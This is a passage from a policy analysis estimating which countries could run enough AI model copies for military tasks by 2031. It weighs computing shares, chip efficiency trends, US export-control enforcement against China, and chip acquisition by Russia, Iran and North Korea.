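The six are the United States, China, France, the United Arab Emirates, India and South Korea. Canada and Saudi Arabia narrowly miss.

The number of copies needed is the least well supported of these inputs. The only figures from actual military use are rough, such as the estimate of 110 copies for Maven's target lists. If most military work needs about that many, almost every state already has enough computing. Nobody has shown that any task needs 10 million copies, though defending a whole country's networks during a war might.

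The share of computing used by the military matters just as much, and a government can change it far faster than it can build a data center. Strider and SCSP's *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025) reports that large new data centers in China serve military applications. This suggests that the share isn't negligible, but Strider sells intelligence about such risks, and the report's statement would be true whether the share were 1% or 20%.

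A fall in the chip time needed for each job could outweigh every other factor in the table. If the chip time for a fixed job fell threefold a year from 2026 to 2031, a state in the starting case would need only about 15 megawatts, which dozens of countries could supply. If enemies' AI improved just as fast and made the job harder, the number of capable states would stay at six. The first outcome seems more likely for translating documents, and the second for attacking a defended network.

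If the threshold is a million copies, China would pass it regardless of enforcement. Even with a 17-fold American lead, China would have about 15 gigawatts, and a tenth of that could run 4 million copies. Enforcement affects whether China reaches the threshold only if it is around 10 million copies. China might not reach that many even in the milder cases, because its chips do less computing per watt. *Europe 2031* puts China's current share at 11.5% by power but only about 5% in H100-equivalents. If China's 15% share of power in 2031 overstated its computing by the same proportion, China would fall short of 10 million copies in that case too.

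The other four states depend on the United States in a different way, because most of their chips will be American designs and American companies may own many of the data centers. A government that seized a site in a crisis could not count on replacement chips. If lasting capability requires being able to keep adding chips without American permission, only two states have it in the starting case. The count is also two under the AI Futures Project's later shares, because they leave almost no computing anywhere else.

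Russia, Iran and North Korea are not among the 16 states that meet the lower thresholds. If one of them gave half its chips to its armed forces and needed to run 100,000 copies, it would have to get about 120,000 H100-equivalents, or 60 orders of the size the Chinese dealer described. Strict enforcement could plausibly prevent that for several years, unless Huawei began exporting chips in large numbers.
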